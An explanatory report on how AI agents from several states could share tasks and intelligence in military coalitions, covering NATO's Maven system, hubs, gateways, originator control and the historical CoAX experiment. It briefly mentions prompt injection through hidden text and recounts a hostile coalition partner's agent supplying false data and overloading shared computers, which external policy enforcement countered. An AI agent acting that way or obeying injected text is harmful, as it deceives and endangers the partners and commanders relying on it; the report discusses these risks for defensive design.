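# AI agents in multinational military operations: coordination, accountability and shared oversight

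## Military coalitions and the AI agents their members use

A military coalition is a group of states that conduct an operation together, whether or not they belong to a standing alliance such as NATO. Armed forces in some of these states have begun to give parts of their staff work to AI agents. An agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools and memory to pursue a goal over several steps without a person dictating each one. If the states fight together, their agents will have to exchange information and tasks, even though governments tightly control what they share with other states. It is not settled who approves the results, who answers for mistakes or how anyone could test such a network, and coalitions faced much of this difficulty before AI.

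### How a coalition works

States that join a coalition lend forces to a common commander, subject to conditions. A brigade serving under a foreign general still belongs to its own state, which pays and disciplines it and can call it home. The general receives a share of command and control, which comprises a commander's authority over forces and the people, procedures and systems used to exercise it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) defines command as setting the aim and the starting conditions, and control as changing those conditions as the situation develops.

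Each state also remains bound by its own legal obligations. Britain has joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions and the United States has not, so an American officer in a joint headquarters may lawfully propose some actions that a British colleague cannot take part in. Each state issues its own rules of engagement, the orders stating when and how its troops may use force. Many add national caveats, which restrict what their forces may do in the coalition, such as banning flights at night or operations outside one province. A red card holder, a national representative who can refuse a coalition task on behalf of that nation's forces, enforces those limits. If an operation results in a wrongful act, the international law of state responsibility determines which state answers for it.

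Every piece of information also carries a releasability rule stating which countries may see it. A satellite picture, for example, may be open to two allies and closed to the other twenty-nine. In The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight*, Marco Criscuolo, a NATO official responsible for digital policy, described the resulting problem along three axes: five domains of operation, three levels of command and five levels of classification. That makes 75 combinations, without accounting for the number of armies involved.

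In practice, coalition staffs coordinate by hand. *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 report by Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes incompatible networks, national caveats that officers track in "enormous spreadsheets", and language barriers that have contributed to near-fatal incidents. It finds that software could bring real gains by translating, sorting disclosure rules and keeping one shared map, but concludes that the main obstacles are political or bureaucratic. That seems right, and it limits what AI can do here. Software can shorten the clerical work behind a good deal of coalition friction, but caveats and secrecy rules are also government decisions, which faster computers don't change.

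### What an AI agent is made of

An agent has four main parts. The *model*, usually a large language model, interprets the situation and picks the next action. The *tools* are what the model can call on, such as a database search, a route calculator, a sensor or another command system. The *memory* holds what the agent has found so far, and may be kept from one shift of officers to the next. The *control loop* passes the goal and the memory to the model, runs the tool that the model picks, stores the result and calls the model again, until the agent reaches the goal or a person stops it.

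Suppose an officer asks an agent to report anything that could block the coast road, without saying which sources to use. The agent might start with weather reports, find a flood warning, request a satellite picture of the lowest bridge, compare it with last week's picture and write the officer a two-sentence report. The next morning, the agent still has the flood in its memory and checks the bridge first.

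Earlier military software left those choices to people. One example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer of the US Department of War (as the Department of Defense has called itself since 2025), described its origins to Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026). He wrote that analysts spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and that models alerted them when an object of interest appeared. An analyst still chose which feeds mattered and what to do about an alert.

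Richard and colleagues list seven properties that set agents apart from such systems. An agent keeps memory across sessions, reorders its priorities when circumstances change, and chooses which sources to query. Its possible actions can't be fully listed, because it works them out from the goal, and the set of tools and databases it can reach may grow after it enters service. Because each step feeds the next, small variations add up, and the same starting point can lead to quite different results. The last property, which matters most for coalitions, is that agents delegate to other agents, often in ordinary sentences. An agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their answers is called an orchestrator.

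These properties also change the headquarters around the agent. Richard and colleagues use an older scheme by the command theorists Alberts and Hayes, who compared headquarters by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. Agents change all three, often without anyone ordering it. For instance, an agent that picks its own sources determines what information the commander has to reason with, which a staff officer used to decide.

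### Four kinds of agent and the hand-offs between them

A typical AI agent for intelligence work monitors reports and sensor feeds and keeps the shared map up to date. A planning agent drafts courses of action, which are complete options for carrying out a mission, and revises them as the enemy moves. A logistics agent tracks fuel, ammunition, vehicles and unit readiness, and proposes who should get what. A cyber agent searches software for flaws, investigates suspicious network activity and tests repairs.

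Each AI agent in a coalition needs what another produces. A hand-off is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. A national agent is one that a single member state operates under its own rules. In the following invented case, four states each run a national agent.

1. Country A's intelligence agent compares two satellite pictures and writes that a bridge on the main supply road has probably collapsed.
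2. Country B's planning agent reads that sentence and drafts three courses of action. The quickest sends a brigade along the northern road.
3. Country C's logistics agent takes the northern route, works out the fuel the brigade will burn and finds that the only sufficient stock sits at one port.
4. Country D's cyber agent receives the name of the port, examines the software that runs its fuel pumps and reports a flaw that an attacker could use.
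5. A coalition orchestrator combines the four answers into a page for the commander.

The chain is attractive because it could finish before a staff officer found the right number to call, but it has weak points. Country A may forbid Country C to see the pictures, so that C receives only the sentence. An agent may drop the word "probably" between the first step and the second. A provenance record, which lists where a piece of information came from and which agents and people changed it, would let the commander trace the information about the northern road back to two pictures and a guess. If the agents of B and C run on the same model, both may also misread the sentence in the same way. This would be a correlated failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a cause, such as the same model or data source.

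### In service

NATO's main AI system in service is the Maven Smart System NATO, which is descended from the Pentagon's Maven project and supplied by the US company Palantir. It combines data from many command systems into one picture and lets staff apply AI models to that data. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys the alliance's technology, completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after it set out the requirement. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the system is meant to combine intelligence, support targeting and planning, and speed up decisions. Its user is Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from its headquarters (SHAPE) in Mons, Belgium.

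NATO staff first worked with Maven during an exercise, Steadfast Deterrence, in May 2025. US Army Colonel Arnel David, the head of NATO's Maven task force, told the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which directs NATO's largest exercises, that Steadfast Duel later that year would be the first real test. In March 2026, NATO Vice-Admiral Morley told Janes that the alliance was still "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

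Three months later, on 22 June 2026, the system was formally complete, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO's accreditation board cleared Maven for use on the alliance's classified network in both missions and exercises. The system accepts models from different makers, including France's Mistral AI and the US company Meta. CSET notes that full security approval took a year, while approval on US networks can take eighteen months. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, from 30 November 2026, still calls the capability "initial", but NATO's own account is more authoritative on this point.

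"Technical" here means that the system met its requirements, but staff habits lag behind. David told Forces News that senior commanders were convinced but that his own peers would rather stay with PowerPoint. All 32 member states have access. SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports David's figure of more than 10,000 users.

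The same interview contains the clearest public example of a national restriction enforced by software. If a country supplies an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, NATO staff can attach a tag that keeps it off the targeting screens. Ash Lubecke, the task force's chief of AI, presented this as safer than trusting people to remember the restriction. Lubecke also said the work is heading toward machines that pass data directly to other machines, with people stepping in "when they have to".

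NATO describes Maven as a platform on which language models and other AI applications run, and it has not published any account of national AI agents exchanging tasks through it. The most detailed description of its daily use is in 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Times. According to that summary, SHAPE uses Maven to track Russian troop movements around the clock, and the software suggests options to commanders based on which NATO forces are nearest, how long a strike would take and how much fuel it would need. France and Germany worried about depending on one American supplier, while Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands backed the system.

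Individual countries' militaries, above all that of the United States, use systems that they call agents. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that the department had deployed more than 60,000 of them through GenAI.mil, its internal AI service. Stanley's examples were agents for legal work rather than combat, which search the US legal code and give guidance on the law of armed conflict.

NATO buys in AI capability for cyber defence. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was giving the alliance's core institutions access to its security models, under a programme called Daybreak, to review software, investigate suspicious activity and develop fixes. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports an OpenAI statement that NATO's use has reached 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) in a month. That is heavy use, but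 it is unclear from the figure how much of the work the models do as agents and how much as assistants that answer one question at a time.

### On trial

The most ambitious publicly known military agent programme is the US Agent Network, which the Department of War launched in June 2026. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads it with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Palantir supplies the foundation, and a smaller company, Lumbra, supplies the software that coordinates the agents. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department promises testing "throughout development and fielding", but it does not name any command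 that already relies on the network or mention any ally.

The department also states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Taken literally, this settles who makes the final choice, but not how far the agents shape it by selecting which developments reach the commander and in what form. A promise of testing does not answer that question either. Richard and colleagues, who use Agent Network as their opening example, argue that such promises need an assurance case, which consists of a claim that a system is acceptable, the evidence for it, and the argument connecting the two. They find that the argument is the weak part for agents. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, an intelligence security official inside the department but outside the programme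 discusses the many agents that defence offices are now building. The official called tracking each one's performance a major challenge and thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

In the 2025 experiment DASH 3, in Las Vegas, American, Canadian and British operators worked with seven development teams to test planning software that drafts courses of action. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, a US military news release published by DVIDS, reports that the machines produced options in under a minute, while people needed about 19 minutes. It rates 97 per cent of the best system's options as viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the people's. The comparison somewhat favours the machines because it sets the best of several systems against typical human performance, but the gap in speed is too wide for that to explain it. The release does not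 describe any country's agent working with another's.

The French army has developed its own language model for staff officers, Berthier, and planned to test a French AI command system in a NATO exercise in June 2026 (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*). CSET expects the wish for "sovereign" AI to complicate future operations. Each state that builds its own system adds another that the others must connect to.

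At the 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, which NATO's cyber defence centre organises, participants built AI agents for cyber operations, deployed them and judged the results, according to Yeni Şafak.

### Proposed

On 8 July 2026 the leaders of the NATO states met in Ankara and declared that they were developing "an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud" and adopting powerful AI models. Such a cloud is shared computing and storage that the forces of many members can use. The commitment takes up one sentence of NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration*. The leaders gave no date for the cloud, did not say who would own it and did not mention agents. They also announced more than $50 billion of new procurement but did not say whether any of it was for the cloud.

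Scale, a US company that sells AI systems, made a more specific proposal before the summit. It urged the allies to adopt a common framework for agents and become an "Agentic Coalition", in which national systems join up when decisions are made and each state keeps control of its own. The company has a commercial interest in the idea, and the leaders did not adopt it in their declaration.

US European Command is doing more concrete work with the department's AI office, developing what Stanley called an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative. It would follow shared environments that the two have already built, but Stanley did not say whether allies would take part. Even willing allies would lack common rules for doing so. An official quoted in Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) named some of the missing rules, including how to document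 a model's training and how confident a model must be before anyone acts on its output.

### Agents from several states in a real operation

As of early December 2026, no public record shows AI agents from different states exchanging tasks in a real operation, though secret programmes may exist. Three public cases come close, but each falls short in some way.

The first is PAX-SIX, an exercise that a US intelligence agency led in Hawaii from 2 to 13 November 2026. Participants from the United States, Japan and other countries tried to get their intelligence databases to exchange information. At the Americans' invitation, a Norwegian team brought an AI system and ran it on a closed network with no connection to Norway. When an exchange failed, the system compared the technical manuals, analysed the error messages and suggested a fix. It also translated emails and documents between Japanese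 and English. Nordic Defence Sector's *US used Norwegian AI for intelligence exchange during exercise* (2026) reports good reviews from Finland, Japan and the United States, but its source for them is the Norwegian armed forces, who built the system. One country's AI helped several others to connect, but this was an exercise, and the system did not have to interact with another country's agent.

The United States, NATO and the European Union coordinate military aid and training for Ukraine in a shared digital environment called Sky Blue, and a coalition register synchronizes weapons, training and deliveries. Stanley described both as places where people share data and did not mention AI agents that pass tasks across borders.

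Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, is the closest example from combat. CSET counts it among coalition operations, and Stanley credited the American version of Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets within weeks. US forces carried out those strikes using US systems. The fullest public description of a coalition in which each member brings its own agent and an orchestrator combines the agents' answers is still hypothetical. It is one of five scenarios that Richard and colleagues wrote to consider how such an arrangement could be tested.

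## How agents from different countries are connected

In Richard and colleagues' illustrative coalition scenario, national agents send summaries in ordinary language to a coalition orchestrator, which merges them to support a joint decision. The states then carry out that decision through their own chains of command. The scenario is only a few sentences long and does not specify how a request would travel from one country to another.

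### One request, step by step

In the invented northern road example, suppose Country B's planning agent needs to know whether a bridge on that road can carry tanks.

1. **The agent asks.** B's agent searches its own country's databases, finds nothing newer than last year and writes a question for the coalition.
2. **A gateway checks the question.** A gateway is software at the edge of a national network that compares each outgoing message with the releasability rules. Even the question gives something away, namely that B may send tanks north. B's gateway removes the brigade's name and clears the rest for A and C, but not for D.
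3. **The orchestrator assigns the work.** It asks A how strong the bridge is, and asks C, whose lorries used the road this week, what state the road is in.
4. **The other national agents answer.** Each searches its own data and replies through its own country's gateway. A's engineers measured the bridge with equipment that A keeps secret, so the gateway passes the sentence "the bridge should carry 60 tonnes" and holds back the measurements.
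5. **The orchestrator combines the answers.** C's agent has reported floodwater near the bridge. The orchestrator writes that tanks can probably cross once the water falls.
6. **Each state acts.** The coalition commander picks the northern road. B's headquarters turns that choice into an order to its own brigade, and A and C do the same for their engineers and lorries. The orchestrator commands nobody.

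The gateways are an addition to the scenario. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a supplier's position paper, gives the gateway's job to the agents. A national agent would summarise secret data where they are stored and release only an alert with the secret details removed. That saves a step, but the same model would write the message and check whether it was safe to send. A separate gateway can catch the agent's mistakes.

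### Direct links or a hub

The six steps assume a hub, a single point through which every message passes. Alternatively, each state could connect directly to every other. This would take *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links for *n* states, because each state needs *n* − 1 links and each link serves two states. NATO's 32 members would therefore need 496 direct links, compared with 32 links to a hub. A thirty-third member would add 32 direct links, or one link to the hub.

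If 32 states each use their own data format, connecting every pair directly requires 992 translators, one for each direction of each link. A hub with one common format requires 64, because each state only has to translate into and out of that format. The actual numbers are higher because each state operates many systems. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that participants in a US Army trial compared the current arrangement to a telephone switchboard with hundreds or thousands of separate connections, and a shared hub to a radio channel that each user dials into once.

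The drawback of a hub is that it exposes information to its owner. Even if the states encrypt their messages, the owner can see who contacts whom, when and how often. If B suddenly sends many messages to the country that surveys bridges, the owner could guess where B's tanks may go. An orchestrator that merges answers has to read them, so whoever runs it can read them too. With direct links, only the two states involved have this information.

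If the hub stops, all 32 states lose contact with one another, although their agents can keep working on national data. A broken direct link separates only two states, which may be able to pass messages through a third. Running copies of the hub in several countries helps protect against bombs and power cuts, but less against a software flaw that every copy shares.

A hub also changes who communicates with whom. Richard and colleagues describe a state that connects its system to the coalition orchestrator. Technicians would treat this as an integration job, though it puts the network's earlier test certificate out of date. In their account, joining also changes the lines of communication without any national authority having a say. The partners see a more consistent picture, but each government finds it harder to oversee what its own system contributes.

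### Tracks, raw data and sentences

Countries can describe the same object to one another in very different forms. The table shows what a partner might receive about one low-flying drone.

| Form | What the partner receives | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-format message, such as a Link 16 track | An object with position, course, speed and identity in set fields | Faint echoes that the sender could not identify |
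| Raw sensor data | Every echo the radar recorded, including birds and rain | Very little, but the partner must know how the radar works |
| Natural-language summary | "Probably a small drone heading for the port" | Exact figures, and often the grounds for "probably" |

Link 16 is NATO's secure standard for sharing battlefield data. Raw data would have overwhelmed the computers of the 1990s, according to *NATO's digital arsenal*, an essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Each radar or ship therefore processes its own echoes and shares only confirmed targets, called tracks. It discards any echo it can't identify with confidence, even though combining that echo with other sensors' data might have revealed a target.

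A hypothetical example shows how much that can matter. Three radars in three countries each record a faint echo at the same spot. Without the echoes, the odds that a drone is there are 1 to 9, and each echo is three times as likely if a drone is there as if there is only clutter. One radar's echo raises the odds to 3 to 9, a 25 per cent chance, and its software discards the echo. All three echoes together raise the odds to 27 to 9, a 75 per cent chance, if the radars' errors are independent. If the countries share only tracks, no one can combine the echoes in this way.

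ECFR cites Delta, Ukraine's command and control system, as an example of a system that uses raw data. Delta combines drone footage, radar returns and intercepted signals from every branch of the armed forces, but it belongs to one country. Sharing raw data between countries is harder because the data can reveal how well a sensor works, which governments may be reluctant to show even to allies, and because it takes up far more network capacity than tracks do.

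Sentences are the most flexible form of message. Two agents built on language models can exchange them without first agreeing on a list of fields, and can use them to express doubt, reasons and facts that no format designer foresaw. But "probably" may mean 60 per cent to one agent and 90 to another. Sentences are also hard to check automatically. Software can reject a speed of 9,000 knots for a drone, but Richard and colleagues point out that checks on format and range do not make text safe, because a model may read words hidden in a document as a command. A number in a speed field may be false, but it cannot contain a command. It is probably safest to send a summary with the structured data behind it and a provenance record, wherever the releasability rules allow that.

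### Federated Mission Networking

NATO's existing framework for linking national command networks is Federated Mission Networking (FMN). Each state keeps its own network and connects it to the others for a mission by meeting common standards, so states do not have to buy the same system. Scale AI describes the current work as mainly about networks and sensing. Two systems may therefore meet today's standards and connect while their agents use different definitions of a "ready" brigade. Scale AI wants to extend FMN's principle to recommendations and plans.

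In June 2026, General Patrick Justel, the deputy chief of the French Army staff, disputed that Maven meets those standards. He told journalists that Maven had not integrated FMN's requirements and that France had designed its own command system, Arcadia, to comply with them. Ruitenberg reports that Palantir replied that Maven was "compliant with the principles of FMN", already met two NATO data-security standards and was on its way to official certification. A spokesperson for NATO's military headquarters called Maven compatible and said that nations were free to choose. Colonel David said that Maven already worked with more than ten NATO systems and that the team was focused on "securing final certification". Justel was right that Maven lacked final certification at that point, but the replies contradict any suggestion that it could not connect. France also has an interest in the dispute,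 because it plans to offer Arcadia to other European states.

### The Coalition Agents Experiment

The first full attempt to connect agents from several countries was the Coalition Agents Experiment (CoAX), which ran from February 2000 to 2002. British and American teams worked on it under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The agents, which long predated large language models, were conventional programs that did narrow jobs, such as collecting weather reports from websites, and mostly exchanged structured messages.

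*Coalition Agents Experiment*, by Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues, describes a scenario set in an imaginary part of Africa in 2012. A country called Gao has annexed some land, named it Binni and come under attack from its neighbour Agadez. The United Nations sends a coalition force to keep the two apart. Its members are Britain, the United States and Gao, which the other two distrust. The coalition plans to clear land with a firestorm so that observers can watch the area more easily and safely.

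The designers grouped the agents into domains that matched the human organisation. Britain, the United States and Gao each had a domain, and other domains covered the joint headquarters, the weather and the field observers. Every domain had a manager, which registered agents and enforced rules, and a matchmaker, where agents could advertise their services. A shared software layer let agents find and message one another, and it removed failed agents from its registry.

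The rules, which the designers called policies, limited what agents could do without specifying how they should do their work. One policy required agents in the air headquarters to encrypt all messages, and another barred any agent from belonging to the British and American domains at once. Software outside the agent enforced each policy, so it was meant to hold even if the agent was faulty or hostile. Administrators could change a policy without rewriting the agent.

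In the demonstrations, the teams connected two real military planning systems that had previously been separate, the British Master Battle Planner for air missions and the American CAMPS for airlift. An intermediate agent could translate only partly between them because the two systems define a mission differently. In CAMPS, a mission is any collection of flights, each by one aircraft from one place to another, while a mission in Master Battle Planner has to return to its starting point and may involve several aircraft. No translator could therefore have turned some of the American missions into valid British ones.

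Gao then gave its coalition partners false information to push the firestorm westward. When that failed, its agent tried to overload the coalition's computers. A guard program detected the agent's heavy resource use, triggering an automatic policy change that cut the agent's share. An operator could cut it further by hand. The paper explains this defence in detail, but not how the coalition recognised the false information, which is harder to detect because a false report uses no more computing power than a true one.

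Other episodes tested how well the network handled change. An hour before the strike, news broke that the target area overlapped a safari park. Agents collected the animals' positions from electronic tags, planners revised the targets, and a coordination agent checked the new plan for clashes with other headquarters. Later, an enemy attack forced a surveillance aircraft to withdraw, and an administrator moved its agents to a ground station without losing their work.

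Allsopp and colleagues conclude that connecting older military systems at short notice is "relatively straightforward" if the agents share a minimum set of standards, and easier when a system exposes more of its internal data. The evidence for this is limited, because the developers staged the demonstrations themselves, reported no error rates, and had yet to handle partners that join or leave unpredictably. The most useful idea for today's agents is to enforce rules from outside the agent, since nobody can list in advance everything a language-model agent might do. Software can easily check whether a message is encrypted or how much memory an agent uses, but it is much harder to check whether a freely written sentence reveals a plan.

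### The backbone trials of 2026

Two programmes are building connections that a network of agents would need. NATO's Digital Backbone Experimentation (DiBaX) mainly tests communications. The US Army is developing the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative with NATO allies, and its data backbone is meant to carry sensor and targeting data along the alliance's border with Russia and Belarus.

DiBaX took place in Latvia from 19 to 30 October 2026 under Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that develops new capabilities. Nearly 100 companies from more than 20 countries took part, according to Jauns.lv's *Latvijā norisinās līdz šim vērienīgākais NATO jauno tehnoloģiju eksperiments* (2026). El Español's *La OTAN pone a prueba la resiliencia de las comunicaciones militares* (2026) describes three lines of work:

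- setting up a private 5G network for NATO forces on the host country's mobile infrastructure
- switching between radio frequencies, satellites and links that scatter signals off the lower atmosphere when an enemy jams one of them
- using 5G signals to detect moving objects such as drones.

Jamming affects what form of message is best to send, because it can force agents onto a backup link. If that link has less capacity, tracks and short summaries may still get through when raw data can't.

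The trial ended with a two-day event called Federated Unified Sensing and Effects (FUSE). According to Shephard Media's *NATO FUSE exercise plays out real-world scenario*, FUSE joined DiBaX to NATO's counter-drone and targeting projects. The targeting project's goal is to more than halve the time between receiving information and making a decision, while people keep authority over attacks. According to IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting*, NATO calls the work experimentation rather than procurement and wants an architecture that members can connect to without buying identical equipment.

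The eastern-flank backbone has already carried data across borders. A US Army team spent six months building it and opened it to allies at an event in Wiesbaden, Germany, from 15 to 18 June 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Italy were among the countries that connected. Captain Bennett Hellman, a US machine learning engineer, told Stars and Stripes that within a week the team had taken in Lithuanian radar data and sent it to Finnish systems of the kind platoon leaders would use. By late June, six other nations had joined the United States on the network. Hellman described it as a permanent network for tests and exercises, so it is not yet in operational service.

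In November, American specialists and Romanian troops combined three radars from three manufacturers into one national air picture in four days, without changing the equipment, according to Gândul's *Comandantul Armatei SUA în Europa laudă Armata Română pentru o performanță*. UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank*, summarising a Breaking Defense report, adds that data from one American-made radar went onto the backbone.

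Major General Christopher Norrie, acting commander of US Army Europe and Africa, cited the Romanian trial as a model for the whole initiative. *US Army, European allies weaving ‘nation-to-nation kill web’ on NATO’s eastern flank* (Adamowski, 2026) quotes the goal as "One kill web, nation-to-nation across the eastern flank". According to Știrile ProTV, information in a traditional kill chain travels from the front line to a decision-maker and back. A kill web quickly passes sensor data to whichever weapons and operators can use it.

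The Romanian result is good evidence that engineers can combine different types of radar quickly. It is weaker evidence about coalitions, because all three radars fed one country's picture. Sending Lithuanian radar data to Finland was a better test of exchange between countries, though it did not involve a request or a task. NATO has planned a harder test. Brigadier Chris Gent told Janes in May that at least two states would pass targeting data over the backbone in a "sense to shoot" event before the end of 2026. No result was public by early December. Romania's defence ministry describes the whole initiative as a concept that is still evolving (Cozmei, 2026, *Comandantul Armatei SUA din Europa dă exemplu ce a făcut Armata Română*).

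As planned, the backbone would answer some of the objections to a hub. Each state would keep control of the data it provides, and the network should keep working when an enemy attacks or jams parts of it. But Major Ben Johnston, a British officer serving with an American air defence command, said in DVIDS's *U.S. Army air defenders in Europe highlight the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative* that common standards were "not quite met by nation to nation". Norrie expects AI to use the shared data to generate thousands of options for attacking targets. None of the published accounts describes one country's agent giving a task to another's.

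### Who controls the common software

Admiral Pierre Vandier, the head of Allied Command Transformation, believes AI can get around much of the standards problem. On 25 November 2026 he told journalists that AI now lets dissimilar systems work together, and called this extraordinary news for NATO. Boursorama's *L'IA, qui bouleverse déjà la façon de faire la guerre*, which carries a report by the news agency AFP, adds that AI does not make common standards completely obsolete.

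The case for the claim is good where formats are the obstacle. A language model can read two technical manuals and help write a translator, much as the Norwegian system did when exchanges failed in Hawaii. If translators become easy to produce, needing 992 of them may be practical. But a translator can't restore echoes that a radar discarded, or add the return leg that the British planner required and the one-way American airlift lacked. It also can't grant permission to share data. Admiral Vandier accepts this last limit. According to Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*, he said that NATO has the technology but lacks the ability to share classified data on a large scale, and called keeping secrets in a commercial cloud a major problem.

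Another objection, from ECFR's essay, is that whoever defines the common standard gains power over how allies operate and upgrade their forces. The essay's main example is the Government Reference Architecture, new American software for running drones from different manufacturers. The software is nominally open source, but the US Air Force manages its integration, updates and distribution. Developers at two European drone makers told ECFR they could not see substantial parts of the code. Some elements fall under ITAR, the American rules on arms exports, which could restrict sales of European drones built around the software.

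The essay's strongest evidence comes from Ukraine. Britain and France supplied the country with Storm Shadow cruise missiles (SCALP in French), but the mission-planning software and data fell under US arms-export rules (ITAR) and needed US approval. Ukraine therefore could not initially fire the missiles at targets inside internationally recognised Russian territory.

The missile restriction is stronger evidence than the complaints about drone software, because it affected a real war and the complaints come from companies with a commercial stake. However, the American leverage over Storm Shadow came from export law, software and data, not from a message standard. A state can adopt an American message format and write its own software to use it, but it has much less freedom if it depends on American code, updates or maps. ECFR's argument is therefore more persuasive for software and data than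 for standards in general.

States that use AI to translate between formats would have less need to accept a single standard, but they could become dependent on whoever supplies the model and the cloud it runs on. The large cloud providers that Vandier mentioned, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, are all American. A state can avoid some of this dependence by running a model on its own closed network, as the Norwegian team did.

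The eastern-flank backbone raises the same issue. In July 2025, Defense News (2025) named Palantir's Maven as the plan's data-sharing system. Hellman now describes the backbone as a "common open-source architecture that anybody can plug into". The ability to connect is useful, but it does not settle who may inspect, change or withdraw the software that participants connect to.

Scale AI, a supplier, argues that separate national systems would become "AI islands", unable to connect in a crisis. It proposes a "Sovereignty Rheostat" with three dials, which set where data stay, which partners may see the results and how far agents may act. For a NATO air-policing mission over the Baltic, agents could query allied sensors and share alerts but otherwise only make recommendations. For a purely British operation, the data would stay in the UK and the agents could do more. The dials are a helpful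 way to describe the choices, but the paper reports no test of them in a coalition and leaves the details of governance and assurance to later papers.

ECFR wants participating governments to have full access to the common code, and wants it controlled by a multinational body instead of one state. It argues that if Washington refuses, the European Union should build its own architecture with Britain, Canada, Norway and Ukraine, despite the high cost. Parts of a European alternative already exist. France has Arcadia, and *EU project to link battlefield sensors advances after 8-nation live test* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports progress on a sensor-sharing project led by the French company Thales. In a NATO operation, both would still have to exchange data with Maven.

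## How intelligence agents share and merge what each country knows

Even a perfect connection between two countries' networks carries only what each government is willing to release. Governments are especially careful with intelligence, because a report can expose the satellite, listening station or informant behind it.

### Six steps from sensor to commander

In the invented northern road case, suppose the coalition wants to know whether an enemy missile battery has moved into a forest beside the road.

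1. **Collect.** Country A's listening station picks up a short radio call from the forest.
2. **Assess.** A's intelligence agent compares the call with older recordings and writes that it probably came from a missile crew.
3. **Mark for release.** The agent proposes a label and an officer confirms it. The label lets B, C and the coalition headquarters read the sentence, but keeps the recording inside A.
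4. **Share.** A's gateway sends the sentence to everyone on the label.
5. **Merge.** The coalition orchestrator combines it with a satellite picture from B and a villager's account from C, and estimates how likely it is that the battery is there.
6. **Report.** A symbol for a probable missile battery appears on the commander's map.

The second and third steps conflict. To judge how good A's assessment is, a partner would need the recording, which is what A most wants to protect.

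### Originator control

Under originator control, the country that produced a piece of information decides who else may have it, even after sharing it. Country B may read country A's sentence, but needs A's consent to forward it to country D.

Staff officers can follow this rule by asking before they forward a document. Agents make the rule harder to apply because they combine several reports into new sentences. A strict approach is to share a merged report only with countries cleared for every source. If one source is open to countries A, B and C and another to A, B and D, only A and B may read the result. A summary of ten reports, each closed to a different one of NATO's 32 members, would be open to 22.

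An agent's memory adds another problem, because B's agent may read A's sentence on Monday and use it on Tuesday to answer a question from D. A cautious design would restrict everything the agent writes after it has read a restricted item, but the restrictions would accumulate until it could release almost nothing. Alternatively, B could run a separate copy of the agent for each group of recipients, but that uses more computing power and gives different allies different information about the same forest.

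Originator control limits which reports an agent may read, and the agent then chooses among them. NATO's AIDA software already does a simple version of this. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes it as an assistant on the alliance's classified network that finds documents, answers questions in ordinary language and cites its sources. Readers can use the citations to check which documents went into an answer, but not which ones the search left out. An agent that also picks which databases to search has more influence over what the commander sees.

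If the map shows nothing in the forest, there may be no report, country A may have a report it hasn't released, or the agent may not have checked the source that holds it. The commander can't tell from the map which is true. A log of every source the agent queried would show whether it had missed one. Flagging a report that A has withheld is harder, because even a "restricted" notice reveals that A knows something about the forest.

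### What blocks sharing inside NATO

NATO officials mostly blame rules and trust for poor data sharing. Tom Goffus, the alliance's assistant secretary general for operations, said in November 2025 that members had enough sensors to track many air threats but kept the data in incompatible systems. "This is not a technical problem," he said, according to Inside Defense's *NATO official* (2025). Major General Rainer Beeck, a senior NATO cyberspace commander, likewise said, "The problem is the trust," in The Times of Israel's *Integrating AI into defense, states seek delicate balance between armies and industry*.

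Each of NATO's 32 members makes its own rules for using AI and for sharing what the AI produces. On 4 May 2026, Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine who directs NATO's intelligence policy, spoke about AI at a Colorado conference on geospatial intelligence, which uses satellite pictures, maps and similar data to show what is happening where. He described a hypothetical case in which two members' AI models, trained on different national pictures with different labelling conventions, sent one commander contradictory reports. He asked which report the commander should use, "on what basis, with what confidence".

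Accounts of Lynch's remedy differ. Military Times (2026) reports a call for one common AI model across NATO, while Breaking Defense quotes "common AI model documentation". The second version is more likely, since ClearanceJobs also lists standardised documentation among Lynch's priorities. A single model would end the contradictions partly by giving every country the same mistakes, whereas documentation would at least let the commander see why two reports disagree. But the alliance cannot enforce AI standards, as CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* pointed out, so each member would have to choose to comply.

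According to La Lettre's *Les plans de Pierre Vandier pour le cloud de combat de l'Otan* (2026), Admiral Vandier presented the 32 allies with a plan for a combat cloud on 25 November 2026, the same day he warned about keeping secrets in commercial clouds. The combat cloud should be operating in 2027.

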